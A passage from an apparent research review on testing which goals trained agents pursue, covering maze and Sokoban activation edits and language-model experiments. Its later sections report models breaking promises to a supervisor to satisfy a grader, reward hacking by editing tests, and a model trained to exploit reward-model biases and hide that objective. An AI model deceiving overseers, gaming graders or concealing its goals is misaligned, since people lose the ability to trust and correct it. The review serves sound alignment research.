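The 40 per cent is hard to judge on its own, because the new position sometimes lies in the same direction as the old one, and the mouse often ignores cheese far from the top-right corner. When the researchers copied the channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right. It would help to know how often the most likely move changes when someone moves the real cheese to the same positions.

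As a control, they also replaced 11 other channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves, over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But about 70 per cent of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) appeared even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues say the difference is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. The average also includes many corridor squares where the mouse has no real choice, so the results from decision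 squares are more informative.

### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. It sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

To measure the effect, they took the only direct path from the start to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its $n$ moves:

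$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)^{1/n}$$

They removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of 1.0 in each, gave an average of 0.695.

On a 20-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of walking to the target without a wrong move, and 0.695 means about 1 in 1,400. These scores are not success rates, because the mouse may still arrive after a detour. The score can also be high when the mouse almost always takes the wrong turn at the only fork. If it makes the other 19 moves with probability 0.99 but takes the correct turn with probability 0.01, its score is still 0.79.

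The scores therefore need to be compared with the unedited mouse's scores, which Mini and colleagues show only as colours on a map. They also plot the ratio between the two, which shows that the edit raised the score however far the target was from the route to the top-right corner. The share of runs that ended at the target would have been easier to interpret.

The edit worked less well for targets farther from the route to the corner. The mouse is also less likely to pursue real cheese far from the corner, so it seems to treat the edited activation much like cheese.

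Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they didn't find. That is plausible, but the crudeness of the edits could also explain some of the gap. Real cheese produces a pattern of values across neighbouring activations, which one large number may imitate poorly. To find out how much of the gap comes from missing circuits, researchers could copy the full pattern in the 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square and score the result in the same way.

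### Two vectors that each work in one direction

The team also changed all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector:

$$v=A_{\text{with cheese}}-A_{\text{without cheese}}$$

During a normal run, they replaced the activations $A$ with $A+\alpha v$, where $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the vector. At the starting square, this restores the activations of a maze with no cheese. But the activations also depend on where the mouse is, so the same vector was not guaranteed to work in the rest of the maze.

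In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

Turner made a top-right vector in a similar way. He opened a passage to the extreme top-right corner of the grid and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it would normally have stopped short. Subtracting it did almost nothing, and Turner did not know why.

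| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | None | Mouse seeks the cheese less |
| Top-right | Mouse seeks the corner more | Almost none |

If each vector controlled the strength of a desire, we would expect it to be able to strengthen or weaken that desire. The mouse ignores the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square, so its interest in cheese could have increased.

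The pattern makes more sense if the vectors encode facts about the maze. In a maze with cheese, the network already represents the cheese, so adding the cheese vector changes little, while subtracting it removes that information. An ordinary maze often has no passage to the extreme corner, so adding the top-right vector supplies new information and subtracting it removes nothing. If this explanation is right, subtracting the top-right vector should weaken the pull of the corner in mazes where the passage is already open.

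Other results support this reading of the cheese vector. In many mazes, subtracting it has the same effect on the mouse's moves as hiding the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. If subtracting the vector caused a general loss of interest in cheese, the cheese's position shouldn't matter.

The top-right vector is harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner, but if so, subtracting it should lower that priority. Turner found that the vector often transfers between mazes, but that one taken from a small maze can draw the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Perhaps the vector represents a location in the image more than a general goal of going to the top right.

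Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. This fits Turner's view that the mouse has separate pulls towards the cheese and the corner, since the researchers could weaken one without weakening the other. But the mouse would also head for the corner if there were no cheese in the maze, so the result is only modest evidence that the network stores two separate motivations.

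Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on every mouse that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result for the 2-by-2 mouse was somewhat ambiguous.

### Does the channel encode a belief or a desire?

The team first described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that it might just encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. That belief should change when the cheese moves. Telling a hungry person that the restaurant has moved can send them to a new address without changing what they want.

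The team replied that by "motivation" they meant any part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a place, normally the cheese's location. On this definition, changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivations. They also thought that different channels drew the mouse towards cheese under slightly different conditions, which wouldn't happen if the channels only recorded the cheese's position.

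The definition is coherent, but it loses the distinction the reader was asking about. The reader's practical worry was that editing beliefs may not reliably control a more capable agent. If the plan were complicated enough, it would be hard to predict which false belief would make the agent do something like put all the red balls in a blue basket. The team agreed.

Retargeting can't distinguish a false belief about the cheese from a new desire for a place, because either would send the mouse to the edited square. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which the mouse knows where the cheese is but doesn't want it. Animal researchers create such situations with reward devaluation, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that if an animal then quickly stops pursuing the outcome, this is evidence that it has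 a goal and not just a habit. More generally, they consider flexibly combining goals with new knowledge to be perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

The existing mouse has no memory and doesn't learn during the test, so it couldn't find out that cheese had lost its value. But an experimenter could train a new mouse in mazes where the colour of the floor shows what cheese is worth. Touching the cheese would earn a reward on a blue floor and a penalty on a red floor, where the mouse would earn its reward at an exit instead. The mazes would need loops so the mouse could go around the cheese. The experimenter would then find the channels that track the cheese and edit them to mark an empty square on the shortest route to the exit.

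| Floor | If the channels encode the cheese's position | If the channels encode a pull towards a place |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Mouse goes to the marked square | Mouse goes to the marked square |
| Red | Mouse goes around the marked square | Mouse goes to the marked square |

Only the red floor distinguishes the two explanations. The experimenter could also look for activations that encode whether cheese is good or bad. Those activations would be a better candidate for the mouse's desire, and editing them should make the mouse avoid the cheese instead of approaching it, wherever the cheese is.

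The answer might not apply to the original mouse. Cheese was always worth reaching in its training, so "the cheese is here" and "go here" always required the same moves. Training therefore didn't push the mouse to represent them separately, just as it did little to make the CoinRun agent distinguish the coin from the end of the level. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions the distinction more generally. It proposes that an agent's representation of its situation already separates what matters to its goals from what doesn't, so there may be no purely factual part to find.

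### Where the information about the cheese gets lost

Channel 55 still tracks the cheese outside the corner region, so when the mouse ignores distant cheese, the failure seems to arise later in the network. A follow-up investigation of the same mouse looked for the failure in the last convolutional layer, just before the network combines everything to choose a move.

The researcher compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese began by going up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to each, and further tests showed that high values usually went with moving up. When the cheese was in the training region, high values almost always meant that the route to the cheese went up, but when it was elsewhere, they often matched the route to the top-right corner instead. The mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time and usually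 missed the cheese.

Channel 73 did much the same for moving right. At decision squares where this channel had a high value and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98 per cent of cases, although the cheese was to the right in only 33 per cent.

To check that channel 121 was influencing the mouse, the researcher set all its values to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. This shows that the channel contributes to the failure, but not that it represents a "corner goal". The mouse rarely has to go up to reach cheese in the bottom right, so weakening any upward signal should help there. With the cheese in the top left, the same edit might well make the mouse find it less often. The experiment also doesn't explain why the channel responds to the route to the corner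 when the cheese is far away.

### Plans inside a box-pushing agent

More recent work has studied the activations of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the agent's activations at each square. Some probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Others predicted the agent's own movements. Together, these predictions formed a recognisable plan for solving the level.

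The researchers then edited the agent's plan. They built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, half to test edits to the agent's own path and half to test edits to a box's path. They added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to discourage the short route and encourage the first step of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the last of the network's three layers, 98.8 per cent of edits to the agent's own path succeeded, as did 80.6 per cent of edits to a box's path.

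Random vectors of similar size, tested as a control, succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time for the agent's path and 4.1 per cent for a box's path, so arbitrary interference can sometimes produce the intended behaviour by accident. The maze retargeting experiment would have benefited from a similar control, such as setting one activation to 5.5 in a channel that doesn't track the cheese.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that another Sokoban agent with the same type of network stores its plan directly in individual channels. A high value at a square means that a box there will go in the direction associated with that channel. They tested 10,000 moves to see how often an edit made the agent take a different move of their choice:

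| What they edited | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Channels they had identified | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Vectors from probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well and still be a poor guide to what causes it. The channels for the agent's own movement scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

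The Sokoban edits changed the agent's plan, but not where it located the targets or its tendency to push boxes onto them. When an agent goes somewhere new after an edit, the edit may therefore have changed its beliefs, its goals, or only the route it plans to take.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found a preference that the network doesn't appear to represent as a value. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training, and it generally takes short routes, but the values in its path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network extends possible routes a few squares at a time from the boxes and the targets, and a short route usually connects first and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone who searched the network for a number representing a route's length might find none and wrongly conclude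 that the agent was indifferent to length.

They describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and others introduced for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that this agent plans internally is strong, but there is much less evidence that it has the wrong goal, since the only difference they report between its learned values and the training reward is the harmless one about route length. They also didn't separate "boxes on targets" from a proxy, so this agent still needs a decoupling test in which its plan is visible throughout.

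Researchers have begun to look for goals inside language models too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers a rough map, including the goal's approximate position, from the activations of a model navigating a grid. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) copies internal states from one run of a model to another, much as Mini and colleagues did with mazes, and counts an edit as successful only if the model carries out the new sub-goal without mixing it with the old one.

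## Applying the test to language models

In CoinRun, a program moves the coin, but the features that occur together in a language model's training often aren't objects that can be moved. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model produces an answer and an automated grader scores it. If the grader works well, it rewards the answers that users want. A model that tries to do what the user wants then earns the same score as one that tries to do what the grader rewards, as reaching the coin and running right earned the same score in CoinRun. To separate the two goals, the experimenter needs a case where the answer the user wants is not the one the grader rewards.

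The prompt also states part of the goal, so the experimenter has to consider both the prompt and what the model's training rewarded. And a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which the CoinRun agent could not do when experimenters moved the coin.

### When part of the goal is in the prompt

An early example used a prompt rather than reinforcement learning. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the unknown values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had responded.

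The ten dialogues served the same purpose as the training levels. They fit both "ask for any value you need" and "ask at least one question before answering", and an expression with no unknowns separates the two. The prompt also told Gopher to give the answer once it knew all the values, but it still asked a needless question. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user something before answering, though "copy the pattern of the examples" would describe the behaviour just as well.

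Arghal and colleagues tested whether an attractive but useless object would distract a newer model from the goal in its prompt. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all of these runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key in the grid.

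The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. That second figure is based on few moves, because about 97 per cent of all moves were optimal. Some pickups may also have been accidental, since the model picked up the key automatically by stepping on its square. And because almost any step brings the model either closer to the key or farther from it, a model unaffected by the key might still make around half of its non-optimal moves towards it. The 75 per cent figure therefore suggests that the key attracted the model, but not very strongly.

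In a separate set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The researchers paired each grid with a control that had the same layout but no key.

| Result | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that picked up the key | 67.3% | – |

The model took the path with the key 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if it had chosen at random. It may have preferred the key, or it may have favoured that path for another reason, such as its direction. The best comparison would be how often it took the same path in the twin grid. The success rates differ by only about four percentage points, which could easily be chance.

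Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from the model's training, since keys usually lead to progress in games. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have suggested that the key mattered. Replacing the key with an equally prominent object without those associations, such as a spoon, would help separate these explanations.

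The researchers had already ruled out some simpler strategies in grids without keys. When they reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, performance did not change significantly. A model that had only learned to go right would have done badly in the reflected grids.

The researchers also used probing to help determine whether the model's wrong moves came from a wrong goal or from an inaccurate representation of where things were. They trained a small network to recover the map from the model's activations before it began reasoning. The network identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and its best estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the recovered map and found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this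 map.

More than half of the apparent mistakes are therefore consistent with a model that was heading for the goal but had an imprecise picture of the grid. But some of these matches must be due to chance, because several moves are often equally good. Across all moves, the recovered map fitted the model's behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did (82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on the recovered map, against about 87 per cent on the real grid).

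The probing used grids without keys, so it can't show whether the model misidentified the key as the goal or identified it correctly and moved toward it anyway. It is also unclear how much the recovered map affects the model's moves. When the researchers copied in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent had been moved, the model's choices changed only if the activations were copied in every layer at once.

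### When the model recognises the test

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research separate what the grader rewards from what users and developers want. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a scoring program in training or evaluation, or a monitor when the model is in use. A model that earns high rewards is not necessarily reward-seeking, since the CoinRun agent earned them without representing a grader at all.

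The easiest test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case where this exposed reward-seeking. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata, which indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model, a late checkpoint (saved copy) from a training run of OpenAI's o3, reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

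Other models noticed the conflict and treated it as a test. One sided with users, as a model that cares about them would, but its reason was that graders would reward this. Another called the stated grader preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how common such reasoning is. But they show that siding with the user in this kind of test is weak evidence against reward-seeking.

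A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is pursuing the intended goal or a proxy. The model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its reasoning often doesn't clearly explain its final action.

### Why one planted belief is not enough

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model further on generated documents, such as articles, memos and textbooks, that all treat a false claim as true. For example, one set described an OpenAI grader that gave higher scores to code written with list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. Another set described a grader that gave higher scores to explicit loops, which do the same job step by step.

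Each set had about 4,600 documents, which described what the grader or another authority preferred. The researchers left out any description of how AI models behaved, because a model might simply have imitated that behaviour. They also chose matters of style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors.

Suppose a model learns from documents that the grader likes comprehensions, and it starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too, which the researchers call belief transfer. Højmark and colleagues point out that the documents could instead have made the model more likely to write comprehensions just by mentioning them.

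The researchers' first attempt failed because of belief transfer. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which a fictional European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities changed by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't show which authority a model had been trained to please.

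The solution was to plant two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, while another authority $D$, such as users, prefers the opposite, written $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that contain $f$, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here is how some imaginary models would score when the grader is set against users:

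| What the model does | Comprehensions when the grader wants them | Comprehensions when users want them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Usually follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Writes more comprehensions because they are on its mind | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Both copies read about comprehensions equally often, so the extra attention to them cancels out. Belief transfer is no longer a good explanation for following the grader, because the documents state outright that users want the opposite. The model can still suspect it is being tested, but this matters less because the researchers have changed what it thinks the test rewards.

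Differences in percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent and has little room to move. The researchers therefore used log-odds for most comparisons, replacing each rate $R$ with $\ln(R/(1-R))$.

### Checking the method on models with planted preferences

Nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary model follows, so the researchers first tried the test on models for which they did know. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

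On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model's average gap slightly favoured the grader over users, despite its training. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training in pleasing users had worked least well. Compared with the original, the trained model had moved towards users on all four sets. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in preference than at establishing which authority a model favours overall.

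Planting the beliefs also weakened the preferences the test was meant to measure. Before the extra training, each of the three models followed its own authority in about 70 per cent of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards, each did so in only 37 to 46 per cent, still about three times as often as it followed either of the other two authorities.

### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law against one another in pairs, which required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

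This comparison is stronger evidence than any single gap. If later checkpoints had only become better at remembering the documents, all the gaps should have grown. Instead, the increase was clear on the short Python tasks and mixed on two of the other sets that the researchers analysed most closely.

Style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model can finish its work only with a restricted tool, and to get the necessary access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

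| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the grader supposedly wanted roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate close to 87 per cent before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Learning that the leadership demanded honesty made little difference, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The model's honesty therefore depended heavily on which authority it thought wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model had a reason to falsify a regulatory report.

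In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule and considered whether it was being tested for honesty. It concluded that it wasn't, because the grader would run the code and fail an unfinished task. It then planned to break the promise and described this as deception.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. This behaviour, known as reward hacking, doesn't necessarily involve reward-seeking, since a model could edit tests out of habit without considering what would score well. But a model that hacks in many ways is a good candidate for reward-seeking.

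The researchers measured the average gap in the grader's favour over the three pairings that included the grader, for comprehensions on short Python tasks:

| Model | Before training in reward hacking | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The 86 is the difference between two rates, which could be 93 and 7 per cent, and not the percentage of the time that the model obeyed the grader. The gaps are consistent with Redwood's independent impression that its training had affected gpt-oss-120b more than Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing tests can't easily explain why the models became more responsive to a grader's preferences about Python code.

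### Limits and objections

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The run included no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. Højmark and colleagues note that the test compares only the authorities they chose, so a model might give more weight to something the test left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

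A small gap would be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a model that shows no reward-seeking may not have learned the beliefs, or may have learned them but not used them in the task. In the promise-breaking task, only about 1 per cent of Kimi K2.5's answers mentioned what it had learned about error handling, and it almost never wrote the style of error handling that the documents described, regardless of who was supposed to want it.

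Most of the reported rates come from a single trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82 to 86 per cent. This narrow range is reassuring, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily and the researchers used an earlier version of their training method.

The documents about one authority may also have been more believable than those about another. This could bias any single gap, but it couldn't easily explain why the gap grew during training, since every checkpoint learned from the same documents. The researchers considered several other explanations for the growth, including longer reasoning, and found none of them adequate. Later checkpoints may still have become better at recognising coding tasks as the kind that graders score. This would count as reward-seeking by the researchers' definition, but it would change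 when the model takes graders into account, not how much they influence it.

Critics question whether thinking about the grader is a fault. People who set a task often want whoever does it to consider how they will judge the work, and a prompt rarely makes clear whether they do. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the style tests, where the prompt doesn't specify loops or single quotation marks. As with the yellow gem and the red line, it is hard to say that the model violated anyone's intention. The objection is much weaker for the broken promises, where the model knowingly deceived its supervisor.

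Another objection is that people who use current models every day often see little reward-seeking. This is compatible with the test results, perhaps because a model follows one policy when a task looks graded and another when it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

Their test also can't show why a model wants the grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake would follow the grader, but so would one that seeks approval to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Planting beliefs about whether the grader has any power over the model's future might distinguish the two, because only the second should lose interest in a powerless grader.

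The method may stop working as models improve, because a more capable model could realise that someone had planted its beliefs and hide its usual behaviour. The researchers searched the models' answers for signs that they doubted the planted beliefs and found no clear cases.

### A model whose hidden objective is known

A decoupling test is easier to judge when the model's actual objective is known. In 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to investigate it. Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). The new model's objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

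The researchers began by training the model on documents describing 52 such biases. According to the documents, reward models favour, for example, answers that recommend films and recipes that include chocolate. They then generated several answers to each of many questions and trained the model to prefer the ones that exploited the most biases. They left out five biases at this stage, removing every example in which one of them appeared or could have applied.

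The training examples could teach the model separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes and recommending films, or they could teach it to do whatever it believed reward models favour. The five biases omitted from the examples can show which it learned. A model with separate habits would have no reason to exploit those biases more than before, while a model with the general objective would exploit them using what it had read in the documents.

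The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of the five omitted biases and for five of the others. The preference training made the model exploit biases in both groups more often. Since the training never rewarded it for exploiting the omitted biases, this is good evidence that it learned something more general than the rewarded habits. The comparison with the model before preference training is essential because text describing a bias might be enough to make a model display it.

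The result could also come from a general tendency to act out whatever the documents described. One test would be to add documents about habits that supposedly get low scores from reward models. A model that pursued high scores should avoid those habits, while a model that acted out what it read might adopt them.

The model exploited the omitted biases less when the researchers trained it only to imitate the high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones. How a model generalizes from examples of the same behaviour can therefore depend on the training method.

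Finally, they trained the model to conceal its objective. Before this training, an automated questioner could often get the model to admit that it was exploiting reward models. Afterwards, the model almost never admitted this, even when the questioner already knew, but it still exploited the biases as before. Its behaviour on the omitted biases was now much better evidence of its objective than its answers were.

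The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the network that appeared when the model exploited various biases and when it read the documents describing them. In the original Llama model, the same pattern responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so it doesn't represent only reward models. Suppressing the pattern and retesting the omitted biases would show whether the behaviour depends on it.

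The model is useful for calibrating tests because a test that finds no general objective in it has probably missed something. But the right answer is less certain than in a maze, where anyone can check where the cheese is. The researchers know what they tried to teach the model, but their main evidence that it learned the general objective is itself a decoupling test.

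## What a result supports and which explanations survive it

Suppose a researcher tests a CoinRun agent on 20 distinguishing levels. In this invented example, an agent that seeks coins would get the coin in 95 per cent of such levels, and an agent that runs to the end of the level would get it by accident in 30 per cent. The trained agent gets it in 6 of the 20.

If the levels are independent, the evidence for the end-runner over the coin-seeker is the ratio of the probabilities that they would produce this result:

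$$\frac{0.30^6\times 0.70^{14}}{0.95^6\times 0.05^{14}}\approx 1.1\times 10^{13}$$

Each missed coin multiplies the odds in favour of the end-runner by 14, and each collected coin divides them by about 3. After 20 levels, odds of ten trillion to one would outweigh almost anyone's prior belief in the coin-seeker.

The odds are only that high if the researcher is certain of the 95 per cent. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the test is faulty, for example because the coins vanish when the game shrinks the image. A coin-seeker that can't see the coins would get about 30 per cent, like the end-runner. The odds against the coin-seeker then fall to about a thousand to one. Checking that the coins are visible would strengthen the conclusion much more than running another 20 levels.

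An agent might instead fetch a coin only when the coin is close to its route, and otherwise run to the end. If 30 per cent of the coins in the test are that close, this agent also gets 30 per cent. The result rules out an agent that seeks coins anywhere, but it fits this agent exactly as well as one that always runs to the end. Ten thousand more levels of the same kind wouldn't separate the two if the researcher recorded only the total.

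To separate the two remaining explanations, the researcher could put every coin close to the route but out of the runner's way, for example on a ledge one jump above it. Suppose the agent that likes nearby coins would get 90 per cent of these and the end-runner 5 per cent. Each coin collected multiplies the odds for the first agent by 18, and each coin missed multiplies the odds for the end-runner by 9.5. Three levels with the same outcome would shift the odds by a factor of at least several hundred. Even strong evidence for the end-runner would leave other explanations, such as an agent that just keeps moving right, which is why Langosco and colleagues needed the permeable wall.

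### How far an experimenter can narrow the goal down

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines how far this narrowing can go. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and the paper distinguishes two reasons why this can fail.

Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity representational unidentifiability. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes what an agent should do. An agent that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four squares will behave exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can tell the two sets of rewards apart, but this doesn't matter because they express the same preferences on different scales. Constant rewards are more awkward. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason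 to prefer any action, so anything it does is optimal and no behaviour can rule this explanation out. Amin and Singh set this case aside and ask only for a method that works when the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

The other reason is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards express different preferences but the environments tried so far don't distinguish them. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps another square $y$ is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through $y$ whenever this adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that $y$ is rewarding. In a further maze, the agent prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11, which gives some evidence of their relative value. The agent that fetches only nearby coins may likewise value both the coin and the end of the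 level, but not value the coin enough to go far out of its way for it.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any environment can remove this second kind of uncertainty quickly. The method has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay on one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding square. A similar series of rounds finds the least rewarding one.
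2. On each remaining square, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that sends it to the best square or the worst. If it takes the gamble at even odds, the square is worth no more than halfway between worst and best. The experimenter then offers a gamble with a lower chance of the best square, and so on, halving the uncertainty each time.

One environment can test many squares at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of squares and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. For 100 squares and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 environments are enough: 7 to find the best square, 7 to find the worst and 7 to place the rest between them.

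Amin and Singh regard it as unrealistic for an experimenter to set the probability of moving between any two squares, so they also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. With 25 mazes chosen one after another, each to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 mazes picked at random, it was 0.97 at best. Someone planning a decoupling test can likewise choose each new level after seeing which explanations survived the last one.

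The proof depends on assumptions that trained networks often break. The agent must act optimally in every environment it is given, including unfamiliar ones, but a CoinRun agent sometimes falls into lava. The strongest results also assume that the experimenter sees what the agent would do from every square, not just the path it took. Finally, the agent must have one fixed reward over squares that the experimenter has listed. If the mouse in the maze has several goals that depend on context, no such reward exists. The method might then return a reward that fits badly, or leave only a reward that is the same everywhere, which fits any behaviour and so doesn't explain the mouse's.

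### Knowing the goal and still not knowing what happens next

A researcher who has identified an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because its choice also depends on what it believes its actions will cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They generously assume that the agent has a model of how the world works, that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in training, and that the agent always picks the decision with the best expected result by a goal the observer knows.

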